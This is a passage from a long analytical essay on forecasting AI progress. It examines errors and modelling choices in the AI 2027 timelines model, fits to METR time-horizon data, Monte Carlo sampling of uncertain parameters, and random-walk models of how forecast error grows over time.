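V = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

where m₀ is the multiplier at the start, m₁ is the multiplier once superhuman coders arrive, p is the progress made so far and P is the total progress needed. It then averaged V with 1, because AI doesn't speed up the growth of computing power. The central value for m₀ was 1.1, meaning that AI tools already made algorithmic progress 10% faster.

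For dates before the start, p is negative and V falls below 1. In titotal's backcast, AI progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 of its 2024 speed, which made current progress about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. If the multiplier measures progress relative to having no AI tools, a value below 1 would also mean that the tools slowed researchers down. titotal calculated that this equation could match the past only if m₁ were 1.17, in which case even superhuman coders would barely speed up research.

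The AI Futures Project attributes the problem to a programming mistake. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the extra progress, V − 1, and then add 1 back. With his estimate of 8.5 for m₁, the corrected multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder is 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the published code. Going back in time, the corrected multiplier approaches 1 but never falls below it.

The mistake had therefore made modelled research too slow in the past and too fast in the future. Correcting it delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the modellers' own, moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The modellers hadn't run the backcast before publishing,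 and they acknowledge that doing so would have revealed the mistake.

The corrected multiplier roughly matched the average of six people's estimates of how much AI had sped up research at various times, within the uncertainty of those estimates. Nobody has measured the true values, and the six included Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, who helped make the equation, so the match mostly shows that the equation now agrees with its makers' beliefs.

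After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons much better, which the modellers attribute largely to luck. The exponential curve fitted the three earliest systems worse but did better from 2024 onwards. It had fitted the early systems well before because two errors cancelled out. The doubling time was too short for the early years, but the mistaken multiplier slowed modelled progress in those years. An analyst who judged the exponential version by its fit to the early systems would have preferred the faulty code.

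### Fits that the simulation did not use

A curve's good fit to past data supports a forecast only if the forecast uses that curve. The modellers' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to these scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance. After that point, the method extended time horizons as before and added several estimated delays.

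Scores that are still rising give little evidence of where an S-curve will level off, so the modellers set the ceiling at 2.0 themselves. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores were already close to their maximum. The modellers reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates, but all of these are above the target score of 1.5, which AI would never reach if the ceiling were 1.4. The AI Futures Project defends its choice using sensible evidence from outside the curve fit, namely METR's estimates and scores that people had already achieved.

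titotal then found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. It drew the date from ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand:

| Source | 80% range for reaching 1.5 on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| The logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's range in the simulation | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's range in the simulation | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal first accused the modellers of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then withdrew the accusation because a table did include them. The modellers have since added a sentence explaining that the fit informed their ranges but didn't determine them. They consider such adjustments legitimate, and Lifland widened his range because he thought the fit understated the uncertainty. Their write-up gave a different reason for adjusting, which was that early 2025 had brought no new record scores and progress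 would probably be slightly slower than the fit implied. Jurkovic's range doesn't follow from that, since it is earlier than the fit at both ends. The modellers now largely agree that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused similar confusion. It showed METR's data beside a rising curve, with a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier. titotal noticed that the model used 10%, that the curve didn't come from the model, and that the graph left out the two earliest systems, which fit the curve less well. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander later cited new METR results that fell near the curve as mild support for their forecast.

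The modellers apologised for the graph and found that a further mistake had made its curve steeper in 2025 than almost any of the simulated paths to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They argue that the model's actual central path was lower, so the new results would have compared even more favourably with it. They may be right, but readers who used the graph to judge the forecast were relying on a curve that differed from that path.

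### Four growth curves compared

titotal compared curves by eye and by simple fitting. In 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, made a more formal comparison using a method from educational testing. In an exam, questions differ in difficulty and students in ability, and a statistician can estimate both together from who answered what correctly. The post treats METR's tasks as the questions and AI systems as the students. A task's difficulty rises with the time people need for it, plus a random amount, because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard.

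The post then tries four curves for how ability rises with release date. A straight line, with two parameters, corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic and a power law, with three parameters each, allow acceleration. An S-curve, with four parameters, eventually levels off. The post estimates how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit, which avoids rewarding a curve merely for having more parameters. The scores are so close that the post treats the four curves as fitting equally well.

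The dates are much further apart. These are for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
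| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves give dates that differ by ten months for the one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. Each interval assumes that its curve is correct. Even then, the intervals are too narrow, according to the post, because its analysis treats human completion times as exact. METR's individual horizon estimates have errors of about a factor of two, so several curves could fit them.

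The result most relevant to *AI 2027* comes from a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a range of values considered plausible before looking at the data, and then use the data to adjust it. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior because METR's data contained almost no information about when the horizon would become infinite. Any such date therefore has to come from the conceptual arguments.

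Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper on time horizons, objected that the post had used only the newer task suite and so left out the trend back to 2019. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When the post's author repeated the analysis with all the data, the four curves' scores were even closer together. But the longer record has a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well, so the scores may be close partly because all four curves miss it. The author considered adding a curve made of two straight lines but didn't fit one.

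The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Kwa replied that METR's method partly accounts for these differences, since its fit includes both hard and easy tasks of each length. The author conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the post's was about five minutes.

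A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems, whereas the post's were ten times shorter than METR's. The gap probably arises because many tasks have only an estimated human time. The post treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician handled such tasks separately. Two careful analyses of largely the same results can therefore produce 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten. The effect on dates is smaller. Using the post's lower figures delays the 125-year horizon by 10 to 12 months for the accelerating curves and by 20 months for the straight line.

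### Matching in an open system

Earth scientists had a similar argument decades earlier. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can establish that a computer model of a natural system is true, because natural systems are never closed (influences from outside the model can always affect them) and more than one model can produce the same results.

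They add that treating a match as proof commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain wets the street, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a pipe may have burst. Similarly, a correct model would reproduce past time horizons, but so would many incorrect ones. The exponential version of the *AI 2027* model roughly reproduced past time horizons because of a programming mistake.

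AI progress is at least as open to outside influences as a river basin. titotal lists influences that the *AI 2027* model left out, including the supply of training data, economic growth, regulation and total investment. A model that omits these influences can match data from a period when they changed little or happened to offset one another, and then fail when one changes sharply.

Other modellers are less strict. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) reports that some writers consider validation essential, some consider it impossible, and others think modellers can only show a model to be wrong. The last position fits the *AI 2027* backcast well, because the backcast couldn't have shown that the forecast was right but did find a nine-month error.

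A poor match with past figures does not necessarily count against a model. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to the earliest systems, because METR measured them on a different kind of task, and notes that a forecaster who thinks growth sped up in 2024 should expect a poor fit before then. This is reasonable, provided the forecaster chooses the period before seeing which one the model fits best. A forecaster who sets aside the early years also can't use them as evidence for the model.

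Oreskes and colleagues conclude that scientists can confirm a model only partially and evaluate it only relative to others. By that standard, exponential growth has more support than its fit to METR's chart. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post about how few tasks recent horizon estimates are based on, points out that the trend covers six years and that exponential growth also appears in other datasets. METR didn't use those datasets to fit its line, so the agreement is harder to explain as an accident of METR's tasks. It still doesn't show whether the exponential is steady or accelerates slightly, and the dates in the table differ depending on which is assumed.

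The modellers' next model begins its simulation in 2012, and they used backcasts of AI's effect on research to choose some of its equations and parameters. This closer attention to the past should catch mistakes like the one titotal found, but figures that helped to set the parameters can't also test them independently. An independent test needs data from systems released afterwards.

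## Turning ranges for parameters into a range of dates

Past data can't determine the value of a parameter such as the threshold, so modellers give each uncertain parameter a range. They then use Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from these ranges, and report the spread of the resulting dates. The method is simple to carry out, but the spread depends on several choices that are easy to overlook.

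### From a judged range to a set of dates

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the inputs to the *AI 2027* model in *Timelines Forecast*. They put the doubling time of the 80% time horizon at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They reached these figures by weighing a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025 against 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark.

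Drawing random values from a range requires specifying how likely each value is. Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. A value below half the median is then as likely as one above twice the median, and no value can be negative. An ordinary bell curve fitted to the same range would make about 1% of doubling times negative.

The two ends of an 80% range determine the whole lognormal distribution:

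median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high/low) / 2.563

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 2.563 is the width, in standard deviations, of the middle 80% of a normal distribution. For a range of 2.5 to 9 months, the median is 4.74 months and σ is 0.50. The median differs slightly from the published 4.5 months because the two ends of the range determine the median of a lognormal distribution.

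Each run of the model then has four steps:

1. The computer picks a percentile at random.
2. It looks up the doubling time at that percentile of the distribution.
3. It does the same for every other uncertain parameter.
4. It puts the values into the equations and records the date.

After thousands of runs, the modeller sorts the dates. The middle one is the median, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of the 80% range.

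### An example with the inputs to *AI 2027*

The doubling formula is enough to show how this works. As before, the starting horizon is 15 minutes, and the central thresholds are 1.5 months of work for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland. Reaching them takes about 10 and 16.3 doublings, or 45 and 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

Now give each threshold a 50% chance and draw the doubling time from its lognormal distribution. Five runs might look like this (the percentiles are invented):

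| Percentile drawn | Doubling time | Threshold drawn | Wait | Date, starting in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 2.4 months | 1.5 months | 23 months | March 2027 |
| 20th | 3.1 months | 10 years | 51 months | June 2029 |
| 70th | 6.2 months | 1.5 months | 61 months | May 2030 |
| 45th | 4.5 months | 10 years | 73 months | April 2031 |
| 95th | 10.8 months | 1.5 months | 108 months | March 2034 |

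With a very large number of runs, the median wait is 60 months and the 80% range is about 30 to 124 months, or from autumn 2027 to summer 2035.

The formula also shows how much of this spread comes from each input. The wait t is the doubling time T multiplied by the number of doublings n, so their logarithms add. If the two inputs are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too:

Var(ln t) = Var(ln T) + Var(ln n) = 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31

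The doubling time contributes a variance of 0.25, the square of σ. The logarithms of 10 and 16.3 each lie about 0.25 from their midpoint, so uncertainty about the threshold contributes a variance of 0.06. The doubling time therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the total variance, even though the two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. If the threshold were known exactly, the 80% range would still be about 32 to 115 months.

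This comparison understates how much the threshold contributes to the variance, because it uses only the two central values. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month of work to 1,200 years, or from 9.4 to 23.2 doublings. Using that range instead lowers the doubling time's share of the variance to about 60%.

### What the percentiles mean

If 90% of runs reach the milestone by 2035, the 90% describes the runs. It becomes a forecast only if the modeller accepts the equations and the ranges, and it then expresses the modeller's belief about the date. It isn't a frequency, since nobody has observed how often the milestone came by 2035 across many histories of AI. The modeller could change the 90% by widening one parameter's range, without learning anything new about AI.

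More runs make the answer more precise but not more reliable. With 5,000 runs, the median in the example is accurate to within about a month. Lifland used 5,000 runs for each change he tested in a May 2025 update to the model, and warned that the effects weren't precise to within one or two months. A million runs would remove most of that error, but the range would still be about 30 to 124 months. Every run follows a smooth curve, so the range doesn't include chance variation in progress.

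The percentages are also conditional on events outside the model. *Timelines Forecast* assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies and no major disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) makes its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect later dates than these percentiles give.

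Some published ranges aren't meant to represent what the forecasters believe. Lifland and Jurkovic noted this about the 80% range they drew around their curve for scores on the RE-Bench tasks. The range reflected only uncertainty about the highest possible score.

Which date a modeller quotes also matters, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In the worked example, the most likely wait is about 44 months, the median is 60 and the average is 71, so the three dates run from late 2028 to early 2031. *Timelines Forecast* emphasised that 2027 was one of the most likely years in all its models. In the simpler model, Lifland's update in May 2025 moved the most likely year from 2026 to 2027 and the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

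### Fixed parameters

A parameter fixed at a single value adds nothing to the spread of forecast dates, however uncertain its true value is. The original *AI 2027* code started every run with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and its accelerating curve always made each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the last. titotal criticised both choices and described the 10% figure as one of the most influential parameters in the model.

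Holding the starting horizon fixed makes little difference in the worked example. An 80% range from half to twice the measured value would add only about 1% to the variance, because an error of one doubling is small compared with the 10 or 16 doublings remaining.

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters more. With a ten-year threshold and a first doubling of 4.74 months, reaching the threshold takes 54 months if each doubling is 5% shorter, 39 months at 10% and 29 months at 15%. But the doubling time is already so uncertain that adding this range of reductions widens the curve's 80% range only from about 21–74 months to 19–79 months. The parameter strongly affects any single run, as titotal says, but giving it a moderate range would have changed the overall spread much less.

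Lifland added uncertainty about the 10% in the May 2025 update, which moved the median of the simpler method by one month. Adding uncertainty about software's share of past progress moved it by three months. These shifts are a poor measure of the effect of added uncertainty, which usually changes the ends of the range more than the median. The 80% range widened from October 2025–2039 to April 2026–2052, but the update also included several other changes. The largest was a new treatment of diminishing returns to research, which delayed the median by 13 months.

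### Correlated parameters

The "benchmarks and gaps" method in *AI 2027* adds up the time AI needs to cross gaps such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. If one gap turns out to be hard to cross, related gaps may be hard as well.

Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7. For each run, the computer draws correlated values from bell curves, one per gap, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the gap's lognormal distribution. A run with a long delay for one gap therefore tends to have long delays for the others.

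Suppose there are two gaps, each with a median of six months and an 80% range of 1 to 36 months, which was Jurkovic's estimate for making the system fast and cheap enough. The total depends on how the computer draws them:

| How the gaps are drawn | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 months | 17 months | 69 months |
| At the same percentile | 2 months | 12 months | 72 months |

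Independent draws rarely make both gaps short, so they make very early dates less likely. A correlation of 0.7 gives a result between the two rows. Leaving out a positive correlation makes this kind of model look more certain than its inputs justify, particularly about how soon the milestone could arrive.

Some correlations would narrow the range instead. If horizons double quickly because METR's tasks are unusually easy to train on, a system may need a longer horizon on those tasks before it can replace engineers. Short doubling times would then go with high thresholds, and their effects on the date would partly cancel. Kokotajlo has raised a similar concern about switching from an accelerating curve to a plain exponential while keeping the threshold fixed, because the switch changes what a given horizon means.

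Drawing parameters independently can affect the probability of late dates. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa draws them independently and finds that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns to research. If each had a 10% chance of being that unfavourable (an invented figure), both would occur in 1% of runs with independent draws, but in 10% if they always occurred together.

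### The shape of the tails

An 80% range leaves 20% of the probability outside it, and the modeller's choice of distribution determines how that 20% is spread. The lognormal distribution for the doubling time puts 1% of runs below 1.5 months and 1% above 15 months. Kwa's model uses triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line to a peak, then fall in another, and give no probability to values beyond their endpoints.

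One of his parameters is the gain in effective compute that raises the share of AI research tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%. His range runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Because the distribution is triangular, no run can use a value outside that range, such as 100-fold, so its ends need more care than those of a lognormal range.

Widening a lognormal range for a doubling time can lower its median and raise its mean, making the forecast faster by one measure and slower by the other. For the "benchmarks and gaps" method, Lifland and Jurkovic replaced the doubling-time range of 2.5 to 9 months with 0.5 to 18 months from the point where AI does well on RE-Bench. They did this to allow for a change in the trend and in the kind of tasks. The median fell from 4.7 to 3 months, while the mean rose from 5.4 to 8 months. A tenth of the draws now had doubling times of about two weeks or less, compared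 with 2.5 months or less before.

A modeller might defend the lower median but not doubling times of two weeks. If a distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, widening it to reflect doubt about whether progress will slow down also adds probability to extremely fast progress, unless the modeller moves the centre or chooses another shape. For the horizon a superhuman coder would need on real work, Lifland wanted a longer upper tail than a lognormal distribution has. He kept the lognormal, partly because he expected horizons measured in years to grow faster than exponentially anyway.

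### Several growth curves in one forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic also drew the shape of the growth curve at random, using weights they chose by judgement. The waits below use the median doubling time of 4.74 months and leave out any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Growth curve | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Wait for a 1.5-month horizon | Wait for a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
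| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 45% | 40% | 31 months | 39 months |
| Every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% | 47 months | 77 months |
| Each doubling is 10% longer | 10% | 10% | 75 months | 177 months |

If the threshold is fixed at ten years and the doubling time is lognormal, the constant curve alone gives an 80% range of 41 to 147 months. Lifland's mixture of curves widens this to about 26 to 154 months, mostly at the early end, because he gave the accelerating curve more than four times the weight of the decelerating one.

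Mixing curves includes some structural uncertainty in the sampling, but only about which of the listed curves applies. The May 2025 update made the mixture more flexible. In the simpler method, a quarter of the runs began with accelerating growth, and the chance of switching to it rose as the horizon lengthened. This change moved the median date five months later.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was combining different methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* describes three, including a three-parameter one based on how much AI speeds up work. Each forecaster assigned weights to the methods, and the model combined the results. All three methods gave similar dates, which the project took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the same people set up all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three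 separate teams.

### The median run and the run with median inputs

Setting every parameter to its median gives the median date when a model multiplies independent lognormal quantities, but usually not when it adds them. titotal points out that the median of a sum of two lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians. In the example with two independent gaps, each gap has a median of six months, but the total has a median of 17 months. This is because a very long gap can add years to the total, while a very short one can take at most six months off its median.

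When a simulation mixes curves, median inputs give a separate date for each curve, because there is no median curve to use. With median inputs, Lifland's original time-horizon model gave January 2027 for the accelerating curve and September 2028 for the exponential one. The median of all the runs was August 2027, between the two dates, because the simulation included both curves.

The gap between two models' dates can depend on which growth curve is used for the comparison. With median inputs, the AI Futures Model puts the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about five years later than the date from the older model's accelerating curve, but just over three years later than the date from its exponential curve. The modellers prefer the five-year comparison because the new model's central case also accelerates.

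### Sampling in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR. The modellers assign ranges to the uncertain ones, repeatedly draw a value from each range, and run the full simulation on each set of values. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062.

The modellers correlated the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding with those for how quickly its research taste improves. Some parameters also apply both before and after AI takes over coding. As a result, runs with early dates tend to have faster progress afterwards.

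The modellers measure how progress would accelerate from better research taste alone with a ratio b, which compares the length of each doubling of research speed with the one before:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so b is about 1.2. If m were 27% higher or β 21% lower, β and m would be equal and the doublings would stop getting longer.

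Better taste alone makes successive doublings faster in the 38% of runs where m exceeds β. That share depends on ranges the modellers set partly by judgement, but it is more informative than the median result alone, which doesn't show how close m and β are.

Low values of b are strongly correlated with early dates. b is below 0.7, roughly the value in *AI 2027*'s model of progress after the superhuman coder, in 17% of all runs but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that this relationship is right, because if automation comes later, companies will have accumulated far more computing power, which could make the subsequent progress very fast.

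### Which parameters move the date

A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes when an input changes. Kwa fixes one parameter at a series of values, draws the others from their usual ranges and records the median date each time. In his model, the dates depend most on how quickly returns to software research diminish and how much effective compute further automation needs. The relative importance of labour and compute in research has little effect, because both grow quickly.

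Varying one parameter at a time can miss the effect of combinations. Kwa's median date stays at 2034 even with strongly diminishing returns, and passes 2036 only if automation is very slow. He gets later dates more easily when both parameters are unfavourable, and separate graphs for each parameter don't show this.

The analysis also can't show how much an input matters if that input never varies. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties, but lists a single value for its current rate, fivefold a year. Staff and computing power also grow along fixed paths. His median of 2032 may be a reasonable central estimate, but the spread around it leaves out much of the disagreement over algorithmic progress. He says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

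According to METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter is the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the factor precisely, and expects direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work to give much tighter ranges. Lifland doubts that such measurements would give much tighter ranges yet.

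The same factor affects progress after the automated coder. When a user raised it from 0.90 to 1.00, which removes the acceleration, the time from the automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. This appears to be mainly because computing power grows more slowly in the later years. Other changes that delayed the automated coder to about the same date gave similar results.

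Another option is to replace the whole distribution for one input, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. It offers a standard Monte Carlo analysis and an "aggressive" one that changes only the distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks. Readers who disagree with Davidson about that input can see how much the disagreement affects the results. The page also ranks the parameters by importance, but describes that analysis as superficial.

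### A single path in GATE

By default, a GATE user chooses one value for each parameter rather than sampling it, and the model calculates one path for investment, automation and output. With its median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, but that date has no percentile.

Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks strange, because the program that searches for the best investment path can fail numerically for some combinations of values. A large jump in the result after a small change suggests such a failure.

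Trying several settings by hand shows which way each parameter pushes the result, but not how likely the result is. Combining extreme values is especially misleading, because the combined result can be much less likely than any one of the values. If four independent lognormal parameters had equal effects that multiplied together, setting all four to their 95th percentiles would give a result that only about one run in 2,000 exceeded. To find the 95th-percentile outcome, the user would have to assign a distribution to each parameter, decide how the parameters are correlated and run GATE many times.

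## Chance variation in progress and how error grows with distance

Most of these simulations leave out process noise, the chance variation in progress itself. Each run follows a smooth curve, so the whole spread of dates comes from differences in the parameters. If everyone agreed that time horizons double every seven months and that the milestone is seven doublings away, all 5,000 runs would give 49 months.

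### Shocks that accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe technological change as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have variance σ². The same equation can describe the logarithm of a time horizon, with a positive drift.

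Forecasters more often fit a straight line through the logarithms, which treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a new training method adds an extra doubling to this year's horizon. A forecaster using the straight line expects next year's system to return to the old trend. In a random walk, the extra doubling is permanent, and later progress starts from the higher level.

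To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the past m yearly changes and assume that this average will continue. The average contains m independent shocks, so its variance is σ²/m. Projecting it over τ years multiplies any error in it by τ, and the variance of that error by τ². Meanwhile τ new shocks occur, each adding σ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

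With ten past changes, the formula gives:

| Years ahead | From future shocks | From error in the drift | Total | Share from future shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ² | 0.1σ² | 1.1σ² | 91% |
| 5 | 5σ² | 2.5σ² | 7.5σ² | 67% |
| 10 | 10σ² | 10σ² | 20σ² | 50% |
| 20 | 20σ² | 40σ² | 60σ² | 33% |

A simulation that draws a growth rate at random and then follows a smooth curve includes only the error in the estimated drift. If the range for the growth rate came from these ten changes, it would leave out two-thirds of the variance at five years and half at ten.

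Suppose a milestone is seven doublings away, the forecaster has six yearly changes from which to estimate the drift, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling (an invented figure). If the seven-month doubling time were known exactly, the shocks alone would give an 80% range of about 41 to 59 months. Allowing for error in the drift widens the range to about 39 to 63 months. If the standard deviation were a whole doubling, the range with both sources of error would be about 32 to 84 months.

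Measuring more often does little to improve the estimate of the drift, because the average change depends only on the first and last values. Dividing six years into 24 quarters leaves the forecast error the same, and only a longer record reduces it.

Frequent measurements do help with σ, which the forecaster also has to estimate. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating σ from m changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ², by (m−1)/(m−3). The factor is about 1.3 for ten changes and 1.7 for six. It is infinite for three, because three changes can happen to be so similar that the estimated σ is close to zero.

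### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and σ from the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated σ to pool the results.

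The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to a tendency for shocks in neighbouring years to go in the same direction. They let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors at almost every distance. For a forecast based on ten past changes, this raises the error variance from 7.5σ² to about 12.7σ² at five years, and from 20σ² to about 35σ² at ten.

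The model matches these errors partly because they chose θ = 0.63 to reproduce them. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, a value that their tests mostly rejected. Still, a single value fitted the errors at 20 forecast distances, and they point out that there might have been no value that did. They couldn't establish whether the model was correctly specified, because most of the series were too short.

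The result is also limited because they chose the 53 technologies using the full records, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known that all of them would keep improving. Even in this group, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

Chance variation can make a long-range forecast uncertain even when the trend is strong. Solar panel costs, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year, and a steady decline at that rate would cut the 2013 price by more than 80% by 2030. Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% probability that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

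Replacing calendar time with another variable doesn't necessarily remove this error. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, while the method above, like Moore's law, relates it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The AI Futures Model similarly ties horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Even if its date agrees with a simple trend extrapolation, the same future shock could make both wrong.

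### Whether AI's record fits the method

Farmer and Lafond could test their formula only by pooling many technologies, and AI has no comparable pool. METR's time horizons from 2019 to 2025 provide six yearly changes. Other AI benchmarks would add series, but largely for the same systems, so an unexpected change in one would often appear in the rest.

The method also needs a reasonably stable drift, but METR's doubling time is less than half as long when fitted to data from 2024 onward as when fitted to data from 2019 onward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, finds steady growth equivalent to a doubling time of around five months, but acknowledges that the trend may already have changed. If it has, an average over the whole record would be too slow for the current period, while an average since 2024 would rest on very few years of data.

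*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a change in the other direction. It fits several growth curves to a small number of AI systems, finds that an S-curve has the smallest errors, and forecasts a plateau soon. This is weak evidence against a constant drift, because the paper measures the errors on the same data it used to fit the curves, and its model assumes that progress levels off without major breakthroughs. But if growth is about to slow, a random walk with the old drift will give dates that are too early, however carefully the forecaster estimates the shocks.

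Errors in METR's individual horizon estimates cause a different problem, because a random walk model treats an overestimate as lasting progress. An overestimate also inflates σ by making one change look too large and the next too small. If true shocks have a standard deviation of half a doubling and each measurement has an independent error with the same standard deviation, the measured changes have three times the true variance. Projecting that variance forward would make the forecast range too wide.

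The size of real shocks in AI is therefore hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons have improved faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied. Extending their two fitted curves that far gives shocks of roughly 0.8 and 1.3 doublings a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because falling production costs may not behave like rising scores on software tasks.

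Shocks matter less when the forecast range is already wide. In the earlier example based on the inputs to *AI 2027*, uncertainty about the doubling time and threshold gave an 80% range of 30 to 124 months. Shocks of half a doubling a year would add 2–3% to the variance, and shocks of a whole doubling a year would add about 10%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for a straight-line trend, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Over seven doublings, shocks of half a doubling a year would make a range based on that interval about 70% wider.

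METR's extrapolation has a similar gap because it doesn't account for future shocks. To estimate when AI might reach a one-month horizon, METR randomly altered its past data 10,000 times and extended the resulting trends. The spread of the results shows how sensitive the trend is to errors in the existing data.

### Random improvements in a feedback loop

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this date in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which examines the same kind of equation for AI research. In this equation, if AI does all the research and r is above 1, software efficiency becomes infinite at a fixed time, which they call the explosion time. They replace the equation's smooth growth with separate improvements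 that arrive at random.

In Li and colleagues' model, an improvement of size h multiplies software efficiency A by 1 + h. The average wait for the next improvement is proportional to 1/A^ε, where ε is the growth exponent λ − β. When A doubles, improvements arrive 2^ε times as often. They use Chan and colleagues' averaged estimates of λ and β, which give ε = 0.39. The waits shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

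Randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion, which is still that r is above 1. It does change the date, but so does the meaning of the starting "doubling time", even before any randomness enters. With ε at 0.39, a doubling time of 4.5 months can mean three things:

| Meaning of "doubling time" | Initial growth rate per month | Explosion in the smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| A would double in 4.5 months if it kept gaining the same absolute amount | 22.2% | 11.5 months |
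| A would double in 4.5 months if its growth rate stayed constant | 15.4% | 16.7 months |
| The first doubling takes 4.5 months, including the acceleration | 13.5% | 19.0 months |

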